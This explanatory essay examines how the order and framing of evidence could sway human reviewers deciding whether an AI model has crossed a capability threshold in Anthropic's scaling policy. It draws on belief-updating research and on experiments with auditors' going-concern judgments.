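# How the order and framing of evidence affect judgments that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

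## What a capability-threshold judgment is and where order enters it

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which the developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards or closer analysis. These abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or taking over the work of AI research, could contribute to catastrophic harm. The determination is the formal decision about whether a new model has crossed the threshold. The people who make it read a dossier of evidence (test scores, trials with human participants, surveys, expert opinions and trend lines), and they have to read it in some order.

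Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, and that such frameworks have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### What goes into a dossier

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as supplying expert knowledge of viruses or breaking into software. Computers run and score many of these tests. In others, known as red teaming, human experts probe the model and report what it could and could not do.

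In an uplift trial, participants attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers compare the result with what similar people could do without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biology PhD graduates tried to construct a catastrophic biological scenario. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Anthropic's baseline for performance without the model is what people could do with the tools of 2023.

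Results like these can support opposite conclusions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the description of a later exercise in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

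Anthropic publishes its findings in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies one major model and explains how that model changes the company's view of the risks. A risk report comes out every three to six months, covers all released models and some that Anthropic uses only internally, and assesses their abilities together with their safeguards. The system card for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long, so readers have to decide where to start.

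### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. The research threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might endanger international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic currently looks only at AI research, which it finds easier to assess than the other fields.

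Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.

The other route is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the pace it would have expected without significant AI contributions to research, and at twice the fastest pace it has actually seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 on the basis of expected acceleration.

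"Double" here means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. In Anthropic's worked example, a baseline year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Progress compounds, so a year at double the rate brings a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scaleup rather than an 18-fold one. Doubling what each researcher gets done would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, could be read as meaning either kind of doubling, and Anthropic reworded it in April after readers pointed this out.

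The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on estimates of how fast Anthropic's models would have improved in 2026 without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and of how much of the speed-up automation explains. Each reader also has to decide how strictly to interpret "plausible", "substantially" and "likely", and so sets part of the threshold.

Such judgments can be close. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, Zinner writes. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. With so small a margin, a slight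 change in how someone weighs the evidence could affect the judgment, at least on the question of pace.

### How a review proceeds

A review begins while the model is still in training. Anthropic's staff test several "snapshots", which are copies of the model from different points in training, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. For chemical and biological risks, they report the highest score that any snapshot reached on each automated test. Red teaming and uplift trials take longer, so for Mythos Preview Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, after concluding from automated scores that its abilities were similar to the later version's. A dossier can therefore contain evidence about slightly different versions of the same model.

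Specialists in each field then write up their findings and analysis, and colleagues give feedback. The material goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, who makes the determination.

More people work on a full risk report. Specialists draft it, colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together and share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

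Anthropic's policy requires external review when a report covers a model that the company considers past the automated-research threshold and the report is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to work towards having the external review finished before the board and the trust begin theirs. Although this sets a preferred order for the reviews, the policy's rules on reports, review and governance do not specify the order in which anyone should read the evidence.

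OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the company uses early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one.

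### Why the tests no longer settle the matter

The order of evidence would have little effect on a threshold judgment if the judgment depended only on whether a model's score fell above or below a line. For a while, some tests came close to working this way. A rule-out test is one that any model past the threshold should pass, so failing it shows that a model is below the threshold. Passing shows much less, because the test is usually easier than the threshold. Once new models routinely pass, the test is saturated and reviewers need other evidence.

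Anthropic reached this point with automated research in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older and lower threshold, the ability to do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests had saturated, and the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

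By April, Anthropic was making the point more strongly, writing that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". The remaining evidence was trends in performance, which the company described as very noisy and backward-looking, and reports from staff who had used the model, which it described as inherently subjective. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

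Outside testers had the same problem. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities, but it would have needed more hard tasks to do so. METR instead judged that the model looked roughly on trend and was likely unable to fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research.

A score within the range associated with a capability threshold may not establish that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a test of how well the model could run an influence campaign. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.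 That interpretation may well be right, but it was a judgment that someone had to make after seeing the score.

Mowshowitz calls the assessments "ultimately a function of vibes", though he also thinks that most of the resulting decisions are good. His more useful complaint is that nobody outside knows what higher number would have triggered a biology threshold. Reviewers have plenty of data but no agreed rule for combining it. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, background on earlier models and a few tests of its own. Much of the confidential material behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it.

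### Where order can act

The same evidence should support the same conclusion regardless of the order in which someone reads it. Psychologists call it an order effect when the final judgment changes only because the reading order changed. The effect is called primacy when the earliest evidence gets too much weight and recency when the latest evidence does.

Readers should, however, respond to new evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because further evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6.

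The automated-research evidence of mid-2026 illustrates how order can matter within a single dossier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. Someone who reads about the code first may see the lapses as minor flaws in a capable researcher, while someone who reads about the lapses first may conclude that the model produces code quickly but has bad judgment.

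Early figures and verdicts can also act as anchors, pulling later estimates towards them. The summary of findings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts on page 9, before the detailed arguments.

Publication order can also differ from the order in which the work was done. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, then finished a broader assessment that drew on far more internal information. It published the broader assessment on 5 November and the older observations on 9 November. METR explains this at the top of the later post and directs readers to the broader assessment, but anyone who goes by publication date and skips the note will mistake the older, more limited evidence for the most recent.

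The question a reader is asked can matter as much as the evidence. A framing effect is a difference in judgment caused by the wording of a question or of the evidence, when the facts are the same. METR's headline was that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Both statements can be true, because "could it have crossed?" and "did it cross?" are different questions. Readers go wrong when they treat the answer to one as the answer to the other. The order of the questions may also matter, if answering one brings certain evidence to mind for the next.

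Reviewers also judge each model soon after judging the previous one. A sequence effect is the influence of earlier cases, or of earlier judgments about them, on the present judgment. It can take the form of contrast, where a case seems less like the previous one than it is, or assimilation, where it seems more like it than it is. Over many cases there can also be standard drift, a gradual change in what a judge counts as meeting a criterion whose wording has stayed the same. Comparison is built into Anthropic's system cards, which must explain how the new model changes the analysis in the latest risk report. Some comparison is unavoidable because the acceleration route concerns the pace of progress across models, which makes earlier models part of the evidence. The difficulty is using them as data without also adopting the earlier verdict.

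Order also enters through the sequence in which people take part. The Responsible Scaling Officer reads what specialists have already written, and the board learns of the decision after the officer and the chief executive have made it. Each later person knows what someone earlier concluded, which can influence their own judgment. Whoever speaks first in a meeting may have the same kind of influence.

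Published reviews can show what the documents put first, how someone phrased the question and which model came before, all of which could influence a determination. They cannot show that a different order would have changed the determination, because each review happened once. Testing that requires an experiment in which two groups get the same file in different orders. The argument that order can sway threshold judgments therefore combines the documented features of real reviews with experiments on other people, including students, auditors, graders and expert panels. Auditors are probably the closest match, since they too are trained professionals who read a file of mixed evidence before giving a formal opinion. But auditors work with long-settled standards, while capability reviewers have to judge by a threshold whose wording Anthropic revised more than once in 2026.

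## How people update a belief one piece of evidence at a time

An order effect is an error only relative to a standard of correct judgment, usually Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that specifies how far new evidence should move a belief. Under this rule, the same evidence leads to the same final belief regardless of the order in which it is read. People's final beliefs often do depend on the order, and psychologists have spent decades trying to work out when.

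### The Bayesian standard

Updating a belief is easiest to calculate with odds. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each item in the dossier has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the model has crossed the threshold divided by its probability if the model has not. The reader multiplies the odds by this ratio. A result that is twice as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not doubles the odds, and one that is half as likely halves them.

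A dossier might contain four items, two with a ratio of 2 and two with a ratio of 1/2. A reader who starts with the two items that point to a crossing goes from 50% to 67% and then 80%, and comes back through 67% to 50%. A reader who starts with the other two drops from 50% to 33% and then 20%, and climbs back through 33% to 50%. The two readers should disagree halfway through, because they have seen different evidence, but they end up agreeing because 2 × 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 equals 1 in any order.

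The order of the evidence should not affect the final belief, even when the items overlap. If two tests measure nearly the same knowledge of viruses, the second adds little once the reader knows the first result, so the reader has to work out the second test's likelihood ratio given that result. Swapping the tests changes the individual ratios but not their product, which is always the probability of the whole set of results if the model has crossed the threshold, divided by the probability of the same set if it has not.

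The order of evidence can rightly affect a judgment when it carries information. Scores of 40, 50 and 60 on three successive models suggest something different from 60, 50 and 40, and Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" test is about this kind of trend. Experiments on causal learning often have a similar feature. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes the usual design, in which a cause and an effect are positively related in the first half of the session and negatively related in the second, so that the average relation is zero. A participant who gives more weight to the second half may be showing recency, or may have sensibly concluded that the relation changed. But a reader can work out the order of events from their dates, whatever order the evidence is presented in.

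### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how people depart from Bayes' rule is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In their model a person holds a current belief, treats it as an anchor, and adjusts it for each new item:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the strength of belief after k items, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before the latest item, xₖ. The term s(xₖ) is the person's own rating of that item, R is the reference point the person compares that rating with, and wₖ is the weight of that comparison.

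The order effects come from the weight. For an item below the reference point, wₖ is α × Sₖ₋₁, so negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. For an item above it, wₖ is β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁), so positive evidence has less effect on someone who is already nearly convinced. The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivities to negative and positive evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which bad news has more impact on a person who was expecting good news.

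A worked example shows how large this effect can be. R is 0, so items count as positive or negative on a scale from −1 to +1, and both sensitivities are 1. The reader starts with a belief of 0.5 and reads two items of strength +0.2 and two of strength −0.2. Positive items are evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

| Order of items | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
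| +, +, −, − | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.544 | 0.435 |
| −, −, +, + | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.456 | 0.565 |

The first favourable item adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The first unfavourable item in the top row arrives when belief stands at 0.68, and subtracts 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.136. The last pair therefore has the larger effect. Someone who judges a threshold crossed when belief is above one half would say no after the first order and yes after the second, even though both contain the same four items.

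Each favourable item in the example removes a fifth of the reader's remaining doubt, and each unfavourable item removes a fifth of the reader's belief. If all the items in a dossier point one way, they all cut the same quantity, and the final answer is the same in any order. If the evidence is mixed, some items cut doubt and others cut belief, and their order changes the final answer. With sensitivities of 1, the gap between the two orders is the combined strength of the favourable block times the combined strength of the unfavourable one. Two items of 0.2 together remove 36% of the doubt or of the belief, and 0.36 × 0.36 is about 0.13, which is the gap in the table. The gap doesn't depend on the starting belief, so order would shift the final beliefs of a sceptic and an enthusiast by the same amount. Alternating the items shrinks the gap by about half, to 0.467 against 0.533.

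All this assumes that the reader judges each item against a fixed point, as evidence for or against the claim. People may instead average each item with what they already believe. In that case, s(xₖ) is the level of belief that the item would justify by itself, and R is the reader's current belief. An item that mildly supports a crossing can then lower the estimate of someone who was already fairly sure. Order can also matter when both items support a crossing. Suppose a reader at 0.5 sees one item that would justify 0.9 and another that would justify 0.6. With the same weights, the reader ends at 0.63 if the stronger item comes first and at 0.71 if it comes last.

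Hogarth and Einhorn also expected the effect to depend on when people have to answer. In step-by-step judgment they give an estimate after each item, and in end-of-sequence judgment they give one estimate after everything. For mixed evidence the predictions are:

| Task | Step by step | End of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
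| Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

In a simple task, a person who answers only at the end can anchor on the first item and then adjust once for the rest, often by too little. When the material is complex, it is hard to hold in mind until the end, so people adjust as they go instead, and the last items influence them most. Over a long series, people tire or their view hardens, and late items move them less.

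A capability dossier is both complex and long, and the belief-updating model makes conflicting predictions for those two features. It would therefore be rash to use the model to predict how people would update their beliefs as they read a 245-page system card.

### Laboratory tests

The prediction with the most support is that people who judge mixed evidence step by step give more weight to what they see last (recency). Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, gave 40 students a simulated ship's radar and asked them to decide whether an approaching plane was friendly or hostile. The students had two clues: whether the plane was on a commercial air route, and whether it identified itself as commercial when warned by radio. A plane with one reassuring clue and one worrying clue was friendly exactly half the time. The students made 50 decisions,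 with feedback after each, and learned many of the probabilities well.

Participants then rated a plane that was off the commercial routes but said it was a commercial flight, giving a rating after each clue. The plane got friendlier ratings from participants who saw the reassuring clue last. A similar effect appeared in decisions during training for this combination of clues, but it was not statistically significant for the opposite combination. The task is reasonably similar to a close call about a capability threshold, because the evidence was evenly balanced and the right answer was 50%.

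Practice with feedback did not eliminate order effects in the students, and *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three more experiments with hostile and commercial planes whose results generally agreed with the model. Explicit instruction seems no better. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) trained people to understand the task and assess the items, and still found significant recency. Professional experience may not help either. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that experienced tax professionals were affected by the order of information but not by the client's preference, while inexperienced ones were affected by the client's preference but not by the order.

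The model is less accurate when all the evidence points the same way. It predicts no order effect in that case, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains. Tubbs and colleagues did find larger recency effects when conflicting items were further apart in value, as the multiplication above would suggest. But when the same people judged several combinations, the size of the effect depended mainly on the distance between the two items, whether or not the items pointed the same way. Averaging would produce this pattern, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.6. A dossier in which every test points towards a crossing, some strongly and some weakly, can therefore still produce order effects.

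The predictions for end-of-sequence judgment have weaker support. Experiments with mock jurors have found both primacy and recency, and Qiao and Lagnado suspected that differences in when jurors had to answer explained some of the conflict. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), they gave 159 people a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. One group judged the probability of guilt after every item. Its average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and the verdicts shifted too. The other group read each side's evidence as a block and answered after each block. Order made no significant difference to their final answers.

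Hogarth and Einhorn would classify this as a complex task, so both groups should have shown recency. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who read evidence in blocks form a coherent story of the case, which depends less on which side spoke first. They acknowledge that eight items may not have been demanding enough to make people revert to step-by-step adjustment. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's all at once. The final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last. This difference was in the direction of recency but was not statistically significant, and with fewer than 50 people per group, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

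Participants who answered only at the end showed no visible order effect, but their answers were less consistent with their own assessment of the evidence. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what those ratings implied. Participants who answered after each item stayed close to their implied figures. In the first study, those who answered only at the end and saw the defence last gave an average of 50%, although their own ratings implied 63%.

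The item-by-item result seems odd, because a person who follows Bayes' rule at every step should show no recency. Small departures from the rule at each step may have added up over eight items, or participants may have rated the same item as stronger or weaker depending on what came before it. In the second case, participants combined the items correctly but judged their strength inconsistently. This separate problem becomes more serious when readers see a conclusion first.

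Some psychologists think the belief-adjustment model begins from the wrong assumptions. In *A Quantum Probability Framework for Human Probabilistic Inference*, Trueblood, Yearsley and Pothos (2017) use mathematics from quantum theory, without assuming that anything quantum happens in the brain. To follow ordinary probability, a person needs some sense of how likely every combination of the relevant facts is. Three yes-or-no facts have 8 combinations, and six have 64. People who cannot manage this may consider one fact and then the next, and in the quantum approach "A and then B" can have a different probability from "B and then A". In three experiments, Trueblood and colleagues found that ordinary probability described people better as they became familiar with a task, and that differences between individuals were related to their scores on a short test of reflective thinking. These results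 give more reason than the radar studies to hope that experience helps, though a new kind of capability evidence may be unfamiliar to everyone who reads it.

The belief-adjustment model is also flexible enough to be hard to test. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers it as an explanation for how people behaved in a balloon-inflating game in which each further pump was a gamble. Players could have been evaluating or averaging, and they could have been adjusting their beliefs at every pump, drawing on their experience of a whole series, or switching between the two. The model makes different predictions for these possibilities, so in a natural task researchers have to establish which one applies before they can test the model.

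### An experiment with four cards

Most of these experiments report averages, and an average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moves by ten or that a few people move by forty. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) designed an experiment that can distinguish these cases by showing each person equivalent evidence in several orders.

Sarnoff recruited participants online and showed them two decks of ten cards, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. The majority colour made up 60% of each deck in one version and 80% in another. A wheel spun out of sight selected one deck. Participants drew four cards from it, putting each card back, and after every draw stated the probability that it was the mostly blue deck. They earned more for accurate answers. The screen did not show their earlier estimates, but it showed every card drawn so far, so forgetting the cards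 could not explain an order effect.

The main comparison used draws of three blue cards and one orange card, with the orange card second, third or last. In the 60% version, the correct answer is 69% regardless of order. Average estimates were about 10 percentage points lower when the orange card came last than when it came earlier. Moving it from second to third changed the average by only about 1 point.

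A minority of participants produced most of the order effect. Sarnoff statistically sorted people into two groups by their pattern of answers. In the 60% version, 33 of 47 people showed no significant order effect, while the other 14 gave estimates 38 points lower when the orange card came last. In the 80% version, 11 of 48 people fell into the order-dependent group. These people's estimates often fell below 50%, meaning that they favoured the orange deck after seeing three blue cards and then one orange. Another blue card reversed most of this drop. In the 60% version, people who overreacted after three cards also tended to overreact after four, with a correlation of 0.715.

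This is a recency effect, but it does not closely resemble the one Hogarth and Einhorn's formula predicts. Suppose the first blue card takes a person from 50% to 60%, which was the most common answer in the 60% version and corresponds to a strength of 0.2. The formula then gives a final belief of 67% if the orange card comes second, 64% if it comes third and 60% if it comes last. It predicts that everyone's final belief will fall in two steps of similar size as the orange card moves later. Sarnoff found one large drop, among a minority of people, and only when the surprising card came last.

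A second finding applied to nearly everyone. Later in the session, participants were given a numerical starting probability and updated it for a single card. Sarnoff matched these answers to points in the four-card task where the same person had held the same belief and drawn the same colour. If the current belief sums up all the earlier evidence, the two answers should match. When the last card was blue, final estimates in the four-card task averaged 7 points higher than the single-card answers in the 60% version and 14 points higher in the 80% version. The belief-adjustment formula also assumes that the new belief depends only on the old belief and the new item, so this result counts against its structure as well as its weights.

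"More extreme" here means further from 50% than the same person's answer to the matching single-card question, not necessarily less accurate. In the 60% version, for example, the average estimate after three blue cards and one orange was 68.7%, which is almost exactly right.

The likely cause is that people count up all the cards instead of revising their last answer. Three blue cards and one orange are equivalent evidence to two blue cards, since the orange cancels one of the blues. Yet the participants without an order effect gave estimates 7 points higher after the four cards than after the two. When the colours were evenly split, these participants correctly cancelled them and mostly said 50%. A larger body of evidence seems to persuade people more than a smaller one with the same net content, as long as the evidence leans one way.

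### What this implies for a small panel

If between a quarter and a third of people are strongly order-dependent, the judgment depends heavily on who reads the evidence. At Anthropic a single officer makes the determination, and there would be a 25% to 33% chance that this officer is strongly order-dependent. With five readers chosen independently, the chance that at least one is strongly order-dependent would be between 76% and 87%, and the chance that a majority are would be between 10% and 21%. One reader who is off by 38 points moves a five-person average by almost 8 points, which is enough to matter when the others are close to the threshold.

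Adding members to a panel does not remove the bias if they all read the file in the same order. The order-dependent readers all err towards whatever surprise came last, and a bigger panel only makes the size of the shift more predictable. The risk is greatest when a result arrives just before the decision and contradicts most of the earlier evidence, such as a disappointing uplift trial after a run of high test scores. The correction that Sarnoff observed came with the next card, so a panel that votes right after the surprise has no chance to correct itself.

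The second finding suggests a different source of disagreement. Specialists who have followed the results for weeks may hold firmer views than a colleague who receives their interim estimate and the last result, even if they all have equivalent information. To an outsider, their disagreement would look like a dispute about the evidence.

These rates should not be used directly in a model of a real panel. Sarnoff left out participants who made basic mistakes in half or more of their decisions, which reduced each of the two main groups from 60 to fewer than 50, and the split into two types is partly a product of the sorting method. Card players also have an easier job than reviewers. They know exactly how strong each card is as evidence and can see the whole history at a glance, while a reviewer has to judge how strong the evidence from a saturated benchmark or a staff survey is. But reviewers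 have time to reread, and colleagues who can tell them when they have given the latest result too much weight.

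## What experiments with auditors show

A company's accounts normally assume that it is a "going concern", meaning that it will stay in business. The auditor must decide whether there is serious reason to doubt this. Since the 1980s, accounting researchers have used this judgment and others like it to test whether the order of evidence affects professionals. They give auditors the same evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions.

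### The going-concern judgment

Mankins explains in *The ethics of going concern audit opinions through the lens of universalism* that generally accepted auditing standards require a warning paragraph when there is "substantial doubt" about a company's ability to continue. The evidence is usually mixed. For example, a company may be losing money while it negotiates a promising new loan, and the standards tell auditors to consider both kinds of fact. "Substantial doubt" is a verbal threshold, like "plausible" and "likely" in Anthropic's policy, so each auditor has to interpret it and then decide whether to give the warning. According to *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment* (Koch, Koehler and Yankova, 2016), auditing standards generally have no rules about the order in which to process information.

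Both kinds of mistake do harm. Mankins notes that many public companies had clean audit opinions just before they filed for bankruptcy, and an auditor who gives no warning may have to answer to regulators or a court. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Has ASIC caused auditors to be overly cautious?*, Elizabeth Carson argues that warnings given mainly to satisfy a regulator make audit opinions less informative. A policy adviser at an Australian accountancy body describes the auditor's position as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". A developer similarly risks either burdening a safe model with unnecessary safeguards or releasing a dangerous one without the safeguards it needs.

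The two judgments differ most in what people can learn afterwards. A company either survives the year or fails, and past bankruptcies give auditors a rough idea of how often companies in similar trouble go under. Capability reviewers have few past cases, and they may never learn whether a model had really crossed a threshold. Auditors also have more stable standards, though these have changed too. An American standard of 1981 required auditors to respond to doubts that came up in their ordinary work, and its 1988 replacement required them to consider in every audit whether the company could stay in business. The Spanish standard of 1993 was ambiguous about which of the two it required.

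### From estimates to audit reports

Ashton and Ashton began this line of research in 1988 with five experiments in simplified audit settings. Auditors' revised beliefs depended on the order of the evidence and on how the researchers presented it. The auditors also reacted more strongly to evidence against their current view than to evidence for it. Earlier research had suggested that people in general do the opposite.

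*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reported four experiments with 251 experienced auditors, using more realistic cases. When the evidence was all favourable or all unfavourable, order made no significant difference. When two items conflicted, the auditors showed recency if they gave an estimate after each item, but not if they gave only one at the end. With four mixed items, they showed recency in both formats. This fits Hogarth and Einhorn's idea that people return to adjusting their estimates step by step when tasks get harder, although a capability dossier contains far more than four items.

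These early experiments measured auditors' beliefs, but the public sees the auditor's report. Two studies from 1992 reached different conclusions about whether order also affects the report. Asare asked auditors to choose a report, and those who had read the unfavourable evidence last were more likely to choose one that questioned the company's survival. Messier instead asked auditors for the probability of issuing such a report, and found that order changed their estimates of survival but not this probability. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez (2005), in *El modelo de revisión de creencias como aproximación psicológica*, suggest that this difference in measurement may explain the conflicting results.

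Their own experiment measured both what participants believed and which audit report they chose. They sent a case to 575 Spanish auditors chosen at random from the official register and received 81 usable replies, from auditors who averaged 16 years in the profession. Another 104 participants were postgraduate students of auditing. The case described a fictional drinks company with continuing losses, whose chance of surviving the next year consultants had put at 45%. Participants read two unfavourable and two favourable items on separate sheets, in one order or the other, and estimated the company's chance of survival after each item. Half of them estimated the chance of failure instead, which made no significant difference. They then chose between a clean report, a qualified report that named the problem, and a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion because of the uncertainty.

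| Participants | Items read last | Average final estimate of survival | Clean | Qualified | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Unfavourable | 29% | 1 | 36 | 5 |
| Auditors | Favourable | 51% | 4 | 34 | 1 |
| Postgraduates | Unfavourable | 24% | 1 | 29 | 12 |
| Postgraduates | Favourable | 57% | 13 | 44 | 5 |

The order of the evidence changed the auditors' average final estimate by 22 points. Judging by their intermediate answers, the last two items seem to have almost erased the effect of the first two. Auditors averaged 51% after reading only the favourable items, and also 51% if they had read the unfavourable items first. They averaged 27% after reading only the unfavourable items, and 29% if they had read the favourable items first.

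The effect on reports was much smaller. Most auditors issued a qualified report whatever the order. The difference between the two groups was equivalent to about one auditor in six choosing a report one grade more severe when the bad news came last. It was statistically significant only after Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez combined the participants who had estimated survival with those who had estimated failure. Order had a clearer effect on the postgraduates' reports.

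The case probably limited the effect on reports. The company was in such poor condition that a qualified report was the obvious choice, and the three grades gave auditors a safe middle option. A capability determination has no middle grade. If reviewers had to answer yes or no with a cutoff of 50%, averages of 29% and 51% would produce opposite answers. The experiment therefore offers some reassurance about clear cases but much less about close ones.

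Order may even affect where auditors set their materiality threshold, the size above which an error in the accounts matters. They can revise this threshold during an audit. *Order Effects And The Audit Materiality Revision Choice* reports that auditors were willing to raise it, which can turn an important error into an unimportant one, and that the order of qualitative information significantly affected their revisions. This result is more troubling for capability reviewers, who have to interpret the threshold while reading the evidence. The last thing they read could change both how capable they think the model is and how capable they think it must be to cross the threshold.

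### Reading the whole file before answering

Reviewers of a capability dossier can usually read everything before they answer, so experiments that ask for an estimate after every item may exaggerate the effect of evidence order. Koch and colleagues tried both formats with auditors from a Big Four accounting firm in Germany. They based the case on a real audit of a company in financial difficulty, and the auditors first made their own estimate of its chance of surviving the next twelve months.

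In the first experiment, 161 auditors read four items and gave a new estimate after each. Those who read the favourable items last finished 8.4 percentage points above their starting estimate, and those who read them first finished 4.0 points below it, a gap of 12.4 points. In the second experiment, 92 auditors read eight longer items and answered only at the end, and the gap was 11.7 points.

Having all the evidence available therefore did not prevent recency effects. But in 1993 Kennedy had found no recency among auditors who also gave a single answer after seeing eight items. Koch and colleagues think this was because Kennedy's task was easier. Her items averaged 13 words and came with no background information, while theirs averaged about 73 words and came with a long account of the company. The sections of a system card are far longer than the items in either study.

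The German auditors did not discard the early evidence as completely as the Spanish auditors seem to have. They also showed a smaller effect, perhaps because they started from their own estimates rather than a figure supplied by consultants. This is only a guess, since the two cases differed in many other ways.

### Experience and temperament

Some evidence suggests that experience makes people less prone to order effects. If it made them immune, a developer could avoid these effects by choosing senior reviewers. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that audit experience reduced recency in individual judgments. In Kennedy's study, business students showed recency effects but auditors given the same task did not.

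Other experiments found no such benefit. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, asked 57 auditors to judge a company's internal controls from four items. The recency effect seemed no smaller among the more experienced auditors. In the Spanish study, the postgraduates reacted more to order than the auditors did, but none of three measures of professional experience significantly explained how people revised their judgments. Those auditors had long careers but said they came across going-concern problems only occasionally. A capability reviewer may likewise have years of relevant experience but very little practice with borderline cases.

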